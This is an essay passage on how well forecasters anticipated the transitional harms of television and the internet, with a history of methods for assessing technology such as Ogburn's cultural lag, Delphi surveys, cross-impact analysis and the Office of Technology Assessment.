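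The prominent forecasters had predicted the opposite. As late as 1960, Sig Mickelson, who ran CBS News, wrote of an "infinite broadening of the democratic process". Experience with radio may have misled them. Gentzkow cites research by David Strömberg showing that radio raised turnout in elections for governor during the 1930s, and suggests this may be partly because people can read a newspaper while they listen.

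White's prediction came closest, since television did turn attention from the near to the remote, and local politics suffered most, but he did not mention voting. Arnheim expected viewers to understand less about the world, which fits the survey, but he thought they would feel more involved in politics.

### Theft and violence

Hennigan, Heath and colleagues (1982), in *Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States*, used the freeze to compare crime in places that got television around 1951 with crime in places that got it around 1955. Each group served in turn as the comparison for the other. If theft had risen only around 1951, some other event that year could have been the cause. A rise in the early places around 1951 and in the late ones around 1955 would be much harder to explain without television.

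Larceny, meaning theft without force or break-in, rose both times in state and city data. Burglary, car theft and violent crime showed no consistent effect. Hennigan and colleagues suspected that people felt poor and frustrated after watching characters who lived well. They doubted that viewers were copying thefts they had seen on television.

In a book chapter on the Freakonomics site, Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner report a different result for violence. Cities that got television early and late had similar rates of violent crime beforehand, but by 1970 the rate was twice as high in the early cities. The two findings may be compatible, since an effect on children would appear only when they grew up, years after the station opened. But a gap that opens over twenty years is also easier to attribute to other causes, such as the many other changes in large early cities in the 1960s.

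The public worried about violent programmes. A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings on them in 1954, when about half of American homes had a television. Nobody is known to have predicted that scenes of comfortable living would make people steal.

### Entertainers, cinemas and newspapers

Early stations made many of their own shows, so television at first created local stars. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig 2020) dates this phase from about 1941 to 1955, before national programmes took over. A singer who had filled one hall could reach a whole city. The economist Felix Koenig told the American Economic Association that two mediocre comedians are much less rewarding than one good show. Audiences who could watch the best local singer had less reason to pay to hear the others.

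The published version of *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2023) confirms that the launch of a local television station raised pay most at the very top and harmed workers below the star level. An early draft estimated that top entertainers' audiences grew nearly fourfold and that the top 1% increased their share of entertainers' income by 50%. A later draft put audience growth at nearly threefold, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

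Sarnoff had predicted a revival of local performance. Dunlap warned radio performers who could please only the ear that they "had better watch out", but he thought entertainers in general would flock to television. One of Dunlap's contributors, the theatre owner S. L. Rothafel, known as Roxy, was nearly right that cities would have the actual theatres "and the villages the vision". Rothafel considered this a triumph for the stage and did not mention the people who performed in villages.

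Forecasters gave more thought to cinemas. In 1930 the magazine *Motion Picture Classic* asked whether America's great show places were destined for "the television spider's web". The critic Gilbert Seldes, in the 1930s article *Television Will Replace Movies*, compared the film business to the horse in the age of the car, but expected television to replace it slowly. Sarnoff said in 1931 that the industry "need experience no alarm", and Dunlap agreed.

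By the usual estimates, weekly cinema attendance in the United States fell from about 90 million in 1946 to about 40 million in 1960. Television explains only part of this decline, since attendance began falling in 1947, when very few homes had a set, and families were moving to suburbs far from the big cinemas. But in many markets the share of homes with television rose from zero to 70% in about five years, much faster than Seldes's comparison suggested.

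Dunlap's best forecast was about newspapers. He reasoned that television would use comedians, acrobats and boxers to attract people to advertisements, as newspapers used news, and would become a serious competitor to newspapers some time after 1940. Gentzkow found that newspaper circulation dropped sharply when television arrived, which supports Dunlap's forecast.

### Children's test scores

Arnheim wrote that when people can communicate by pointing, "the mind shrinks". If he was right, children who grew up with television should have done worse at school. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested this in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008). They used the 1965 test scores of American schoolchildren, whose number of preschool years with television depended on when their city got a station.

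An extra year of television before starting school barely raised average scores, by about 0.02 standard deviations, and the data ruled out a loss larger than about 0.03. The gains were largest for children whose mothers had not finished high school and for those who spoke another language at home, which suggests that the effect depended on what television replaced. These results contradict the simple claim that television makes children stupid. School tests cannot show whether adults were mistaking pictures for understanding, so the results do not refute that part of Arnheim's argument.

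### The quiz shows

Dunlap suggested in 1932 that an advertiser might run a guessing contest on television and give prizes to the winners. Quiz shows with large cash prizes became a national craze after *The $64,000 Question* began in 1955. The producers of another show, *Twenty-One*, gave contestants the answers and told them when to lose. In late 1956 they had Herbert Stempel lose to Charles Van Doren, a young university teacher who won $129,000 and became a celebrity. In November 1959 Van Doren admitted the fraud to a congressional committee.

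No federal law forbade rigging a quiz show, so prosecutors could charge the participants only with lying under oath. Congress made rigging a crime in 1960. The rigging is therefore as clear a transitional harm as any in television's history. As with medical fraud on early radio, people could earn a sponsor's money by deceiving the audience, and the law had not yet adapted.

H. V. Kaltenborn, an NBC commentator, came closest to giving a warning in *Television's Tremendous Promise* (1946). He thought television would make less money than radio or film for some years, and that this would tempt the people who controlled it to neglect their social responsibilities. He did consider the years of transition, but he did not mention fraud, and the quizzes were rigged when television was already very profitable.

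### The score for television

The table lists seven harms that occurred and two that people feared but that probably did not occur. Two of the seven are clear hits, so recall is 29%, or 57% with partial hits. Recall for radio was the same, but with so few harms the match means little. Without the cinemas, where television was only part of the cause, recall is 17%, or 50% with partial hits. Precision is 50%, or 67% with partial hits. If we count violent crime as a real effect, as Levitt and Dubner do, one false alarm becomes a hit.

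The two clearly correct predictions concerned the livelihoods of rival businesses, which had owners and magazines to speak for them. Ordinary performers had no such advocates, and forecasters missed what happened to them. Critics of programme content raised a false alarm about violence, though that judgement is disputed, and missed the quiz frauds. The sceptics understood better than the promoters that television would change how people spent their time, but they did not foresee how that would affect elections. The promoters' forecasts of benefits were at least as poor. They expected television to bring peace, inform voters better and replace colleges, and it did none of these.

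| Harm | Forecast beforehand? | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers losing business | Yes, about livelihoods: Dunlap, 1932 | Circulation fell sharply where television arrived | Hit |
| Cinemas losing their audience | Yes, about livelihoods: Seldes, 1930s, though Sarnoff and Dunlap denied it | Attendance more than halved, 1946–60 | Hit; cause partly disputed |
| Stations interfering with one another | In part: Dunlap, 1932, on choosing the wrong wavelengths | The FCC froze licences, 1948–52 | Partial hit: he expected wasted equipment |
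| Lower turnout and less knowledge of local politics | In part, about use of time: White, 1938 | Off-year turnout fell about 2% per decade of television | Partial hit: he did not mention voting, and the prominent forecasts promised the opposite |
| Lost income for ordinary entertainers | No known forecast; Sarnoff expected local theatre to revive | Performers below the top lost income | Miss |
| More theft | No known forecast | Larceny rose after television arrived | Miss |
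| Rigged quiz shows | Only a general worry about owners' responsibility: Kaltenborn, 1946 | Scandal, 1958–59 | Miss: too vague |
| Children learning less | Yes, about the medium itself: Arnheim, 1935 | No fall in test scores | False alarm |
| More violent crime | Yes, about programme content: Senate hearings, 1954 | No consistent effect in Hennigan and colleagues' study | False alarm; disputed |

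## Early methods for forecasting side effects, 1922 to 1995

In 1922, the sociologist William Ogburn described the gap between an invention and society's adjustment to it. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) traces Ogburn's thirty years of work on the subject. Ogburn divided culture into material things, such as machines, and the "adaptive culture" of laws, families, churches and policies that must adjust to them. Machines usually changed first, and he called the delay before the rest caught up "cultural lag". Transitional harms occur during this lag. Factory machines, for example, injured workers for decades before American states made employers compensate them.

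Ogburn admitted in 1922 that he could not measure how far customs and laws lagged behind new machines. Adjustment is often gradual and a matter of degree, and it is hard to say exactly which customs and laws are tied to a given machine. He had named the problem, but he had no way of forecasting it until ten years later.

### A hundred and fifty effects of radio

In 1933 Ogburn and a fellow sociologist, S. Colum Gilfillan, published a list of 150 effects of radio in a survey of American society that President Hoover had commissioned. They wrote that radio had brought isolated regions into contact with world events, helped ships in distress, and favoured contraltos over sopranos because contralto voices transmitted better.

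Roughly one in ten of the 150 entries names a loss, a nuisance or a danger, with about 12 on a strict count and 18 on a generous one. They include "Irritation against possible excesses of advertising", "Rumours and propaganda on nationalism have been spread", and a decline in the phonograph business. Some places had banned radios in cars for safety. The second-to-last entry, "Widens gap between the famous and the near-famous", describes what television did to ordinary entertainers twenty years later.

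Ogburn and Gilfillan were recording effects that people had already noticed, which took no foresight, but they still left out harms that had already happened. John Brinkley had lost his Kansas licence three years earlier for selling remedies on the air, but the list's only entry on health talks is that they had encouraged the "health movement". RCA's shares had collapsed, but the only entry about share dealing is that radio made brokers' offices on ships possible. Another entry, published in the year Hitler took over German radio, is that campaign speeches "tend to be more logical and cogent".

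Readers could also treat the list as pure praise. In Education by Radio (1933), a defender of American commercial broadcasting claimed that the committee had found 150 ways in which radio "contributed to the progress of the nation", even though the list included propaganda and advertising.

### The 1937 report

Ogburn next directed *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a 450,000-word study for the federal government's National Resources Committee. Time's *Whither Technology?* reports that President Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise. Historians have called it the first modern technology assessment.

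The argument rested on how slowly inventions spread. Gilfillan had found that 19 useful inventions took an average of 24 years to go from the first working model or patent to the first practical use, 14 more to reach commercial success and another 12 to reach important use, about 50 years in all. Ogburn reasoned that a government could use those years to study the consequences and prepare for them. According to *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper summary of the time, his committee described the same interval as often "a period of great social and economic maladjustment".

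The committee picked thirteen inventions for immediate study. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) lists them, beginning with the mechanical cotton picker, "which may displace millions of Southern cotton field workers". It also includes plastics, television, air conditioning and the growing of crops in tanks. The committee worried about propaganda on television, but it was much more specific about the cotton picker. It asked, "will the surplus labor of the South flood the northern and western cities", and whether governments would act in time. It thought the effect on Black Americans might be catastrophic.

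Millions of cotton workers, many of them Black, did leave the fields after the Second World War, but historians dispute whether the mechanical cotton picker drove them out. In *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (2005), Grove and Heinicke studied twelve cotton states from 1949 to 1964. They found that hand-picking ended mainly because mechanisation, government farm programmes and lower cotton prices reduced farmers' need for workers, and less because of better wages elsewhere. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, argues that in the Delta region of Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi the labourers left first and the machines replaced them. About three million Black southerners moved north and west between 1910 and 1950, and the National Archives largely credits farm machinery for the shift to the cities in that period. The cotton picker can't explain much of that earlier movement,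 since machines harvested only a small share of the crop before 1950.

The harm predicted in the cotton warning occurred, but its cause is disputed. The warning identified the harm, the people who would suffer and the cities they would move to, though it gave no date. No radio or television forecaster who foresaw a harm had described it so fully. The committee's main recommendation was a permanent board to monitor new inventions. A planning board followed, but Congress abolished it in 1943, before the cotton picker had spread.

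### Asking a panel

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi survey in the early 1950s to make better use of expert opinion in forecasting. They first used it to estimate how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production.

In a Delphi survey, the panellists never meet. Suppose the question is when half of all long-distance lorries will drive themselves. Each expert privately writes down a year. The organiser works out the median, say 2040, and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, say 2035 to 2050, and sends both to everyone. In the usual form, experts outside that range explain why, and the organiser passes on their reasons anonymously. Everybody then answers again. The median after two or three more rounds is the panel's forecast.

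Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, defended anonymity on the grounds that in meetings the person who talks most has too much influence, much of the talk is irrelevant, and people conform. In 1968 he tested the method on 14 groups of students in Los Angeles, who gave about 13,000 answers to about 350 questions that could be looked up in an almanac. Anonymous feedback made the groups' answers more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them less accurate. Because the questions had known answers, the experiments showed little about forecasts twenty years ahead.

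In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Harold Sackman, also at RAND, reviewed about 150 Delphi studies. He found that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's. He thought that organisers asked vague questions, accepted snap judgements and produced agreement by suggestion. He recommended that governments and companies drop the method until someone had validated it.

The Delphi method's biggest weakness in forecasting transitional harms is that a panel answers only the questions it is asked. The stated aims of *Study of Advanced Applications* (1971), a Delphi on computing, were to find out what people would use data processing for and when, and what capabilities they would need. A panel could achieve both aims without mentioning anyone the new uses would hurt.

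### Making one event change another

Delphi also treats each event separately, although events affect one another. In the 1960s, Theodore Gordon and Helmer designed a game called Future, in which one event changed the odds of the next. In 1968, Gordon and a colleague turned the idea into a computer method, which they called cross-impact analysis.

A panel might give a 50% chance that most long-distance lorries will drive themselves by 2040, and a 20% chance that roadside towns will lose a quarter of their jobs by 2045. It might also estimate that if the first happens, the chance of the second rises to 60%. According to the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, the first cross-impact programs took events in random order, decided by chance whether each one happened, adjusted the probabilities of the events linked to it, and repeated the process many times.

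In about 500 of 1,000 runs, the computer decides A before B. A happens in 250 of these, and B follows in 60% of them, or 150. In the other 250, A doesn't happen, so B keeps its 20% chance and happens in 50. In the 500 runs where the computer decides B first, B happens in 100. B happens in 300 runs in total, so its forecast rises from 20% to 30%. If a law cut the chance of A to 10%, the same calculation would give about 22% for B. A government can therefore compare policies by their effect on a harm.

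The example also shows how unreliable the result is. If the computer always decided A first, which makes more sense here, the answer would be 40%. The panel's three guesses also contradict each other, because a 50% chance of A and a 60% chance of B after A imply at least a 30% chance of B overall, but the panel guessed 20%. Finding such contradictions may be the method's best use, though it takes a lot of work, since ten events require ninety judgements about pairs. By 1970 Gordon, Rochberg and Enzer were applying the method to technology assessment, in *Research on Cross-Impact Techniques with Applications to Selected Problems in Economics*, but it could not account for a harm that nobody had put on the list.

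### Finding the harms to put on the list

Raymond Bauer, a professor at Harvard Business School, took up that problem in *Second-Order Consequences* (1969), which grew out of work on how the American space programme would affect society. He doubted that anyone could foresee everything. In an earlier book on the same programme, *Social Indicators* (1966), he and his colleagues had called for regular social statistics that would reveal unexpected changes while they were still small.

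In the 1970s, Joseph Coates, who worked at the National Science Foundation and later for Congress, set out a full procedure for technology assessment. He defined technology assessment as the study of a technology's effects on society, with emphasis on those that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". The assessor defines the problem, lists alternatives to the technology, identifies its effects and evaluates them. Then the assessor works out who can make decisions, what they could do and who has an interest in the outcome. The last steps are to consider changes to the whole system, allow for outside events that might upset the analysis, and draw conclusions. Coates advised repeating the procedure, because later steps often change earlier ones.

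His best-known illustration traces six orders of consequences from television. People get entertainment at home, so they go out less, so neighbours know one another less well. Communities then find it harder to act together, family members depend more on one another emotionally, and some marriages break under the strain. The fourth consequence is close to the fall in turnout that Gentzkow later measured, although he attributed it to the loss of political news. The sixth is much more speculative. If each consequence has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the first leading to the sixth is only 17%.

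In 1971 Jerome Glenn, then a graduate student, invented a simpler tool called the futures wheel. A group writes an event in a circle in the middle of a page and draws spokes to its direct consequences. Each of those consequences gets its own spokes to a second ring of consequences, and so on outwards.

Suppose a group had drawn a wheel in 1922 with "most homes own a radio" in the middle. The first ring might include "families stay in for the evening", "somebody has to pay for programmes" and "one speaker can reach a million people". The second of these leads to "advertisers pay", and then to "sellers of patent medicines buy time" and "listeners take remedies from a man who has never examined them". The third leads to "a speaker whom no party controls builds a following". The last two outcomes describe Brinkley and Coughlin, neither of whom the forecasters of 1922 foresaw.

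This wheel is easy to draw with hindsight. A real group in 1922 would also have written things that never happened, perhaps that churches would empty because people could hear sermons at home. Ogburn and Gilfillan reported that churches that broadcast were said to have gained worshippers. A wheel catches more of the real consequences, but a larger share of its predictions are probably wrong, and it gives no dates or probabilities. Its consequences can still be right when the device in the middle is wrong. The Pew Research Center was impressed by how much a 1982 study got right about electronic information services, even though the study bet on videotex, a system that failed.

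### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress set up its own office to do this work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The law required it to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the two parties, governed the office.

An OTA study usually began when the chair of a congressional committee asked for one. If the governing board approved, the staff assembled a small team and an advisory panel, which deliberately included people who disagreed, such as company scientists, union officials and environmentalists. The team commissioned papers, held workshops and sent drafts to outside reviewers. It then published the likely effects and policy options, with the arguments for and against each option, but did not recommend one. Most studies took a year or two. OTA published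 about 750 reports and papers before it closed.

One of them, *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, came out in September 1994, when few Americans had used the web. It argued that guarding a single computer no longer protected the information in it, because that information now travelled across networks that no single body controlled. It also warned that the law on privacy and electronic commerce had fallen behind. Both warnings were right. Viruses spread by email had done enormous damage by 2000, and companies collected personal data with few legal limits. OTA included a federal privacy commission among its options, but Congress did not create one in the following decade.

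These correct forecasts were useful but not very difficult, since a worm had already disabled thousands of computers on the internet in 1988. The study was also about security and privacy, so the effects of networks on, say, newspapers were outside its scope.

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost a little over $20 million a year. Its critics said that its reports arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform and that other agencies did similar work. Some conservatives also thought it biased, and remembered its sceptical studies of missile defence in the 1980s. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, led an attempt to save it, but Congress withdrew the money and the office closed in September 1995. The debate was mostly about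 cost, speed and politics, and had little to do with the accuracy of OTA's forecasts.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge had meanwhile questioned whether early assessment could work at all. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he argued that while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is "expensive, difficult and time consuming". One of his examples is an early British Royal Commission on the motor car, whose members thought the worst problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

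This challenges Ogburn, who saw the slow spread of inventions as time to prepare. Collingridge would answer that governments spend most of that time not knowing what to prepare for. The time can also be much shorter than Ogburn's fifty years, as it was for television.

Radio supports the second half of the dilemma better than the first. Congress had early warning of interference and failed to act on it. The question of who should pay for programmes, which was open in 1922, fits Collingridge's account well. By the end of 1931 stations had about $48 million invested and took in nearly $78 million a year, according to the same defence of commercial broadcasting in Education by Radio. In 1934 reformers tried and failed to get Congress to reserve a quarter of the channels for non-profit stations.

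Collingridge responded to his own dilemma by arguing that governments should stop relying on forecasts and choose technologies and policies that they can reverse cheaply. He considered a decision good if its errors show up quickly, cost little and can be corrected. He therefore preferred small units with short building times to huge ones that take a decade to finish, and several competing designs to a single one.

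American radio licences offer a modest test of reversibility. The Radio Act of 1927 gave stations short licences and no ownership of their frequencies, so the Federal Radio Commission could remove Brinkley in 1930 by declining to renew his licence, without needing to have predicted him. But he then moved to a Mexican transmitter, beyond the commission's reach. Reversibility also has drawbacks. A company that may lose its licence in a few months will invest less, and a railway or a power grid is worth building only if people expect it to last. Someone also has to guess early on which choices will be hard to undo, which is itself a forecast about the years of transition.

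## The internet, 1968 to 2005: predictions and what followed

Researchers used computer networks for more than twenty years before most of the public had heard of them. ARPANET, the US Defense Department's network, started in 1969. Tim Berners-Lee built the World Wide Web at the physics laboratory CERN around 1990, and in 1993 a browser called Mosaic made it easy to use. Forecasters could therefore watch small online communities, and they already knew how radio and television had turned out. Researchers have since collected more than 4,000 predictions about the internet from 1990 to 1995 alone. That is enough to show how much forecasters' score depends on whose predictions a researcher picks.

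### Communities of common interest

In April 1968 J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor published "The Computer as a Communication Device" (reprinted by Digital Equipment Corporation, 1990). Both men had run the Pentagon office that was paying for ARPANET, then only a plan to connect 14 computers. They predicted that people would form online communities based on shared interests instead of location, and would seldom write a letter or make a purely business trip. They estimated that an hour's connection between Boston and Washington would cost about $16, roughly the same as each working hour of a day trip to Washington by air, counting the value of the travel time.

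Licklider and Taylor described one transitional harm of the internet, and who would suffer it, thirty years ahead. They thought the effect on society would depend on whether being online was "a privilege or a right", and that the network might widen existing differences in intellectual opportunity if only a favoured part of the population had access. American surveys in 2000 found that 78% of college graduates used the internet, against 19% of adults who had not finished high school. The gap narrowed later as prices fell.

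Licklider and Taylor overlooked a harm in their proposal. Everybody would have an OLIVER, a program that would record what its owner read and bought and who the owner's friends were. The two men wanted users to decide who could open their files, and they assumed that an OLIVER would work only for its owner. Advertising companies later compiled very similar records.

### The right effects on the wrong machine

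In 1982 John Tydeman, Hubert Lipinski and their colleagues at the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, published a study of teletext and videotex. Both systems sent text to television sets or cheap terminals in the home, but only videotex let the user reply. The National Science Foundation commissioned the study, which cost $226,000 according to Library Technology Guides. *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (Walton, 1982) reported the researchers' best estimate that close to 40% of American households could use teletext by the early 1990s. Few ever did; the systems were slow and had no common standard. Videotex succeeded on a large scale only in France, where the telephone company gave terminals away.

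Their forecasts of effects were much better. In a passage that the Pew Research Center reproduces, they warned that the new services would also give outsiders information about what each household liked and did. In 1999 the advertising company DoubleClick, which tracked people across thousands of websites, bought a firm that held records of most American households' catalogue purchases. It planned to match these with its own records. DoubleClick dropped this idea in March 2000 after protests and a federal investigation, but no general American privacy law prohibited the plan.

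Tydeman and his colleagues also foresaw news bulletins limited to the topics a household cared about. They inferred that publishers would then not need to cover a variety of subjects or be objective. They expected people who worked at home to abandon the eight-to-five day, and thought this would raise difficult questions about working hours. They were wrong to suggest that networks of voters might back hundreds of electronic slates of candidates and end the two-party system.

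This study is a counterexample to the weaker claim that forecasters predict devices better than effects. Tydeman and his colleagues asked what people would do with a two-way information service in the home, and most of their answers remained correct when the hardware changed. They also had no videotex system to sell. Walton reports that they named privacy, equal access and consumer protection as problems that would grow with use, and acknowledged that few of these problems were new.

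### 244 predictions from the press

*Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) catalogued 244 predictions, mostly from the American press of 1993 to 1995. Book, Frontani and twelve students at Elon University searched a news database for "internet" and related terms combined with "predict" or "forecast". They concentrated on The New York Times and the technology magazine Wired, and added *Being Digital*, a 1995 book by Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

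They copied their method from Ithiel de Sola Pool's study of predictions about the telephone, and sorted each prediction into one of four types:

- People will use the internet in a certain way.
- People will use it in a certain way, and society will change as a result.
- Wide use of the internet will change society.
- Other propositions.

The internet predictions dealt somewhat more with uses, and less with changes in society, than Pool's had. The difference was not significant.

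Book and Frontani did not grade the predictions as right or wrong because most were worded too loosely to measure, but a few can be checked. Negroponte guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000. Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet, expected 300 million by the end of the decade. About 400 million people were online in 2000, and the number did not reach a billion until about 2005. Dave Chalk, a computer journalist, predicted that online shops would take 5% of American retail sales by the end of the decade. They took less than 1%, and did not pass 5% until about 2012. Negroponte and Chalk correctly predicted growth but expected it to happen sooner than it did.

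Unlike Pool, Book and Frontani also looked for what the predictions had missed. They found only one prediction about internet service providers, the companies such as AOL that connected most Americans to the network and became its gatekeepers. They found little about advertising and nothing about pop-up windows, pages designed to trick people into clicking, or the Postal Service's financial crisis.

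Some of the missed effects were benefits. Nobody in the collection predicted that online shopping would make parcel companies very successful, or that businesses would spend far less on long-distance calls. Because the omissions include both benefits and harms, they equally support the weaker claim that futurists miss effects in general and the strong claim that they miss harms in particular.

They concluded that "the successful predictions far outweigh what is absent". They had not graded any predictions, so this is only an impression. Their account of what the predictions missed is also unreliable. They report one reference to spam, but their appendix lists four, all from one New York Times article of 11 May 1994. In the main text they present one of the four as a prediction about personal insults, although the appendix shows that it concerned advertisements by lawyers. They also say that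 nobody foresaw the internet's effect on other communication technologies, yet they quote predictions that it would kill print media.

### Who gets into the sample

The appendix lists only 11 of the 244 predictions under privacy, security or spam. The collectors acknowledged that they had taken predictions mostly from publications whose writers and sources had a stake in the internet's success. Wired, for example, existed largely to celebrate the internet.

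In 2003 Janna Quitney Anderson, also at Elon, had a research class collect predictions from 1990 to 1995 again. Her students read government documents, conference proceedings, technology newsletters and the trade press, and found more than 4,000 predictions by more than 1,000 people, according to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*.

This collection contains many more warnings, and several of the examples Elon University lists are precise. Eric Schmidt, then chief technical officer of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, said in 1995 that viruses would be an "extraordinarily serious problem" over the next few years. He said a criminal with a gun might attack one person, but a criminal with a network could attack a million at a time. The writer Justin Hall expected companies to identify people by what they bought, send them more personal mail than their friends did, and manipulate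 them. Carlton Fitzpatrick, who trained federal investigators in financial fraud, predicted that the networks would feed hate crimes, because racists could now meet every night without leaving home. Lawrence Grossman, a former president of NBC News, thought that manufacturing "grassroots" opinion for special interests would become a mainstream business. A search of the collection for "surveillance" returns dozens of entries.

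Some of these warnings appeared in prominent publications. Schmidt was speaking to The New York Times, which the earlier study had searched, and Fitzpatrick to U.S. News & World Report. Schmidt began his remark with "I think", so a search for "predict" or "forecast" may have missed it. People who promote a technology tend to say they are forecasting, while people who worry about it often just describe the danger. A keyword search could therefore over-represent promoters even when it covers the right newspapers.

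Elon's page gives selected examples, not a count, so it cannot show that warnings were common. Anderson (2005), in *Imagining the Internet*, found that most voices were favourable, although people had never debated a new medium so thoroughly in public. She names five leading critics, including the media scholar Neil Postman and the physicist Clifford Stoll. Critics made mistakes too: in Newsweek in 1995, Stoll mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, and he doubted online business because it had no salespeople.

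### The Long Boom and its ten spoilers

The most famous forecast of the period was "The Long Boom", which appeared on the cover of Wired in July 1997. The futurist Peter Schwartz and the magazine's features editor, Peter Leyden, wrote it as a history of the years 1980 to 2020 and described 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world. *The end of the Long Boom* (Dunn, 2022) calls the central idea "a smug neoliberal fantasy". Knowledge at Wharton's *mapping out the next 20 year boom* reports that the later book assumed sustainable growth of 4% to 6% a year, with low unemployment and no inflation. Over the next two decades the American economy grew by about 2% a year.

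A sidebar to the article listed ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short:

- a new cold war between the United States and China
- technologies that failed to raise productivity
- a Russia run by a mafia or by nationalists who threatened Europe
- a breakdown in European integration
- climate change that disrupted the food supply
- a rise in crime and terrorism
- a wave of cancers caused by pollution
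- soaring energy prices
- a plague that killed upward of 200 million people
- a cultural backlash against progress

Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* confirms that the sidebar's list is genuine. Karpf writes in *The Curse of the Long Boom* that it resurfaces on social media every year or so and that "basically all of those reasons" have come true. That is an overstatement, since Covid-19 killed far fewer than 200 million people and pollution has not overwhelmed hospitals with cancer patients. But the sidebar's predictions have clearly proved more accurate than the article's.

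None of the ten threats to the boom is a harm that the internet would cause. Schwartz and Leyden thought much more carefully about what might stop the boom than about what it might do to people while it lasted. According to Karpf's summary, quoted by the Good Men Project, they assumed that, on balance, nobody would use the new technologies for harm. *Revisiting the Long Boom* reproduces their caveat that theirs was only "one possible future". But scenario planning, Schwartz's profession, involves writing several contrasting futures so that a client can prepare for each. He and Leyden gave the alternatives a sentence or two each, and the Good Men Project argues that publishing a single scenario turned it into a forecast.

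### What 1,286 respondents expected in 2004

In autumn 2004, Fox, Anderson and Rainie used the Elon database to write predictions about the next ten years for *The Future of the Internet* (2005). They emailed technology experts and social analysts to ask whether they agreed, and recipients could forward the invitation. Of the 1,286 people who answered, about half had been online since before 1993. The sample was not random, so the percentages describe only the people who replied.

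| Prediction for 2014 | Agreed | Disagreed | Challenged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one devastating attack on the information network or the power grid | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| More surveillance through networked devices, and more arrests based on it | 59% | 15% | 8% |
| Groups of political, religious or violent zealots grow | 48% | 22% | 11% |
| Most people filter out views that challenge their own, making politics more polarised | 32% | 37% | 13% |

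The respondents were at least as ready to expect harms as benefits. Six of the other predictions were clearly hopeful: better education, more creative work, more civic involvement, better health care, larger social networks with more trust, and secure online voting. Agreement averaged 44% for these six and 51% for the four harms in the table. This is some of the best evidence against the strong claim, because the respondents knew the internet well and mostly liked it. But, like a Delphi panel, they were responding to harms that someone else had suggested.

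Answers to the open questions hint at what respondents would have raised unprompted. When asked what had unpleasantly surprised them about the past decade, respondents mentioned that poorer, less educated and rural people still lacked access. Licklider and Taylor had raised this problem in 1968, and several people in the 2002 study had predicted it.

No devastating attack on American networks or the power grid had occurred by 2014, so the most popular warning was wrong. The surveillance prediction was broadly right. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. The Pew Research Center repeated the exercise in later years, when social media had become the main subject.

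### Crime, spam and collapse

In May 2000 Onel de Guzman, a young man in Manila, released a virus in an email with the subject line ILOVEYOU. It destroyed files, mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book and reached millions of computers within days. The Philippines had no law against writing a virus. The legislature passed one within weeks, but it could not apply to him, so prosecutors dropped the case. As with the quiz shows, legislators outlawed the conduct only after it had done harm. Schmidt had described this sort of attack five years earlier.

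Fraud grew too. Victims who complained to the FBI's internet crime centre reported losses of about $18 million in 2001 and $183 million in 2005, though some of the increase must be because more people knew where to complain. Howard Rheingold, a writer enthusiastic about online communities, had warned in 1993 that "cybercads and charlatans" would use them to swindle others.

One of the four spam predictions was very good. Neil Guy, at a Canadian university, wrote in 1994 that abuse would grow as fast as the medium, and that defences against it would make the network less open. By 2003 companies that filtered email estimated that more than half of it was spam, and that December Congress passed a law against the worst of it. Tony Rutkowski, the director of the Internet Society, had gone further and predicted that widespread spam would "destroy the Network", which did not happen.

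Others made the same mistake. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, predicted in December 1995 that the internet would collapse catastrophically during 1996. The year passed without a collapse, and in 1997 he put his column in a blender with some liquid and drank it in front of an audience. Stewart Brand, another internet pioneer, suggested in 1995 that encrypted transactions might become impossible to tax, but governments went on collecting taxes.

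### The dot-com crash

The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, rose to 5,049 in March 2000 and fell to 1,114 by October 2002, a loss of 78%. Hundreds of internet companies failed. RCA's shares had followed nearly the same path seventy years earlier for a similar reason. Investors were right that the technology would spread, but they paid prices that made sense only if it spread much faster than it did. Forecasts like Chalk's, which predicted that online shops would take 5% of retail sales by 2000, encouraged the mistake.

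Book and Frontani say that their collection contains a forecast of boom and bust, but the passage they quote is only a prediction that the novelty of many commercial sites will fade and that real competition for visitors will then begin. Clearer warnings came later. In late 1999 Anthony and Michael Perkins, who had edited the technology magazine Red Herring, argued in their book *The Internet Bubble* that internet shares were badly overvalued. They were proved right within months, but by then investors had been paying inflated prices for some time.

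### Newspapers and classified advertising

American newspapers' revenue from printed classified advertisements fell 71%, from $19.6 billion in 2000 to $5.6 billion in 2010, according to their trade association. The recession of 2008 explains some of the fall, and people were also reading fewer newspapers. Economists have isolated part of the internet's effect by studying Craigslist, a website where people could post most classified advertisements for free. It started in San Francisco in 1995 and opened in other cities at different times.

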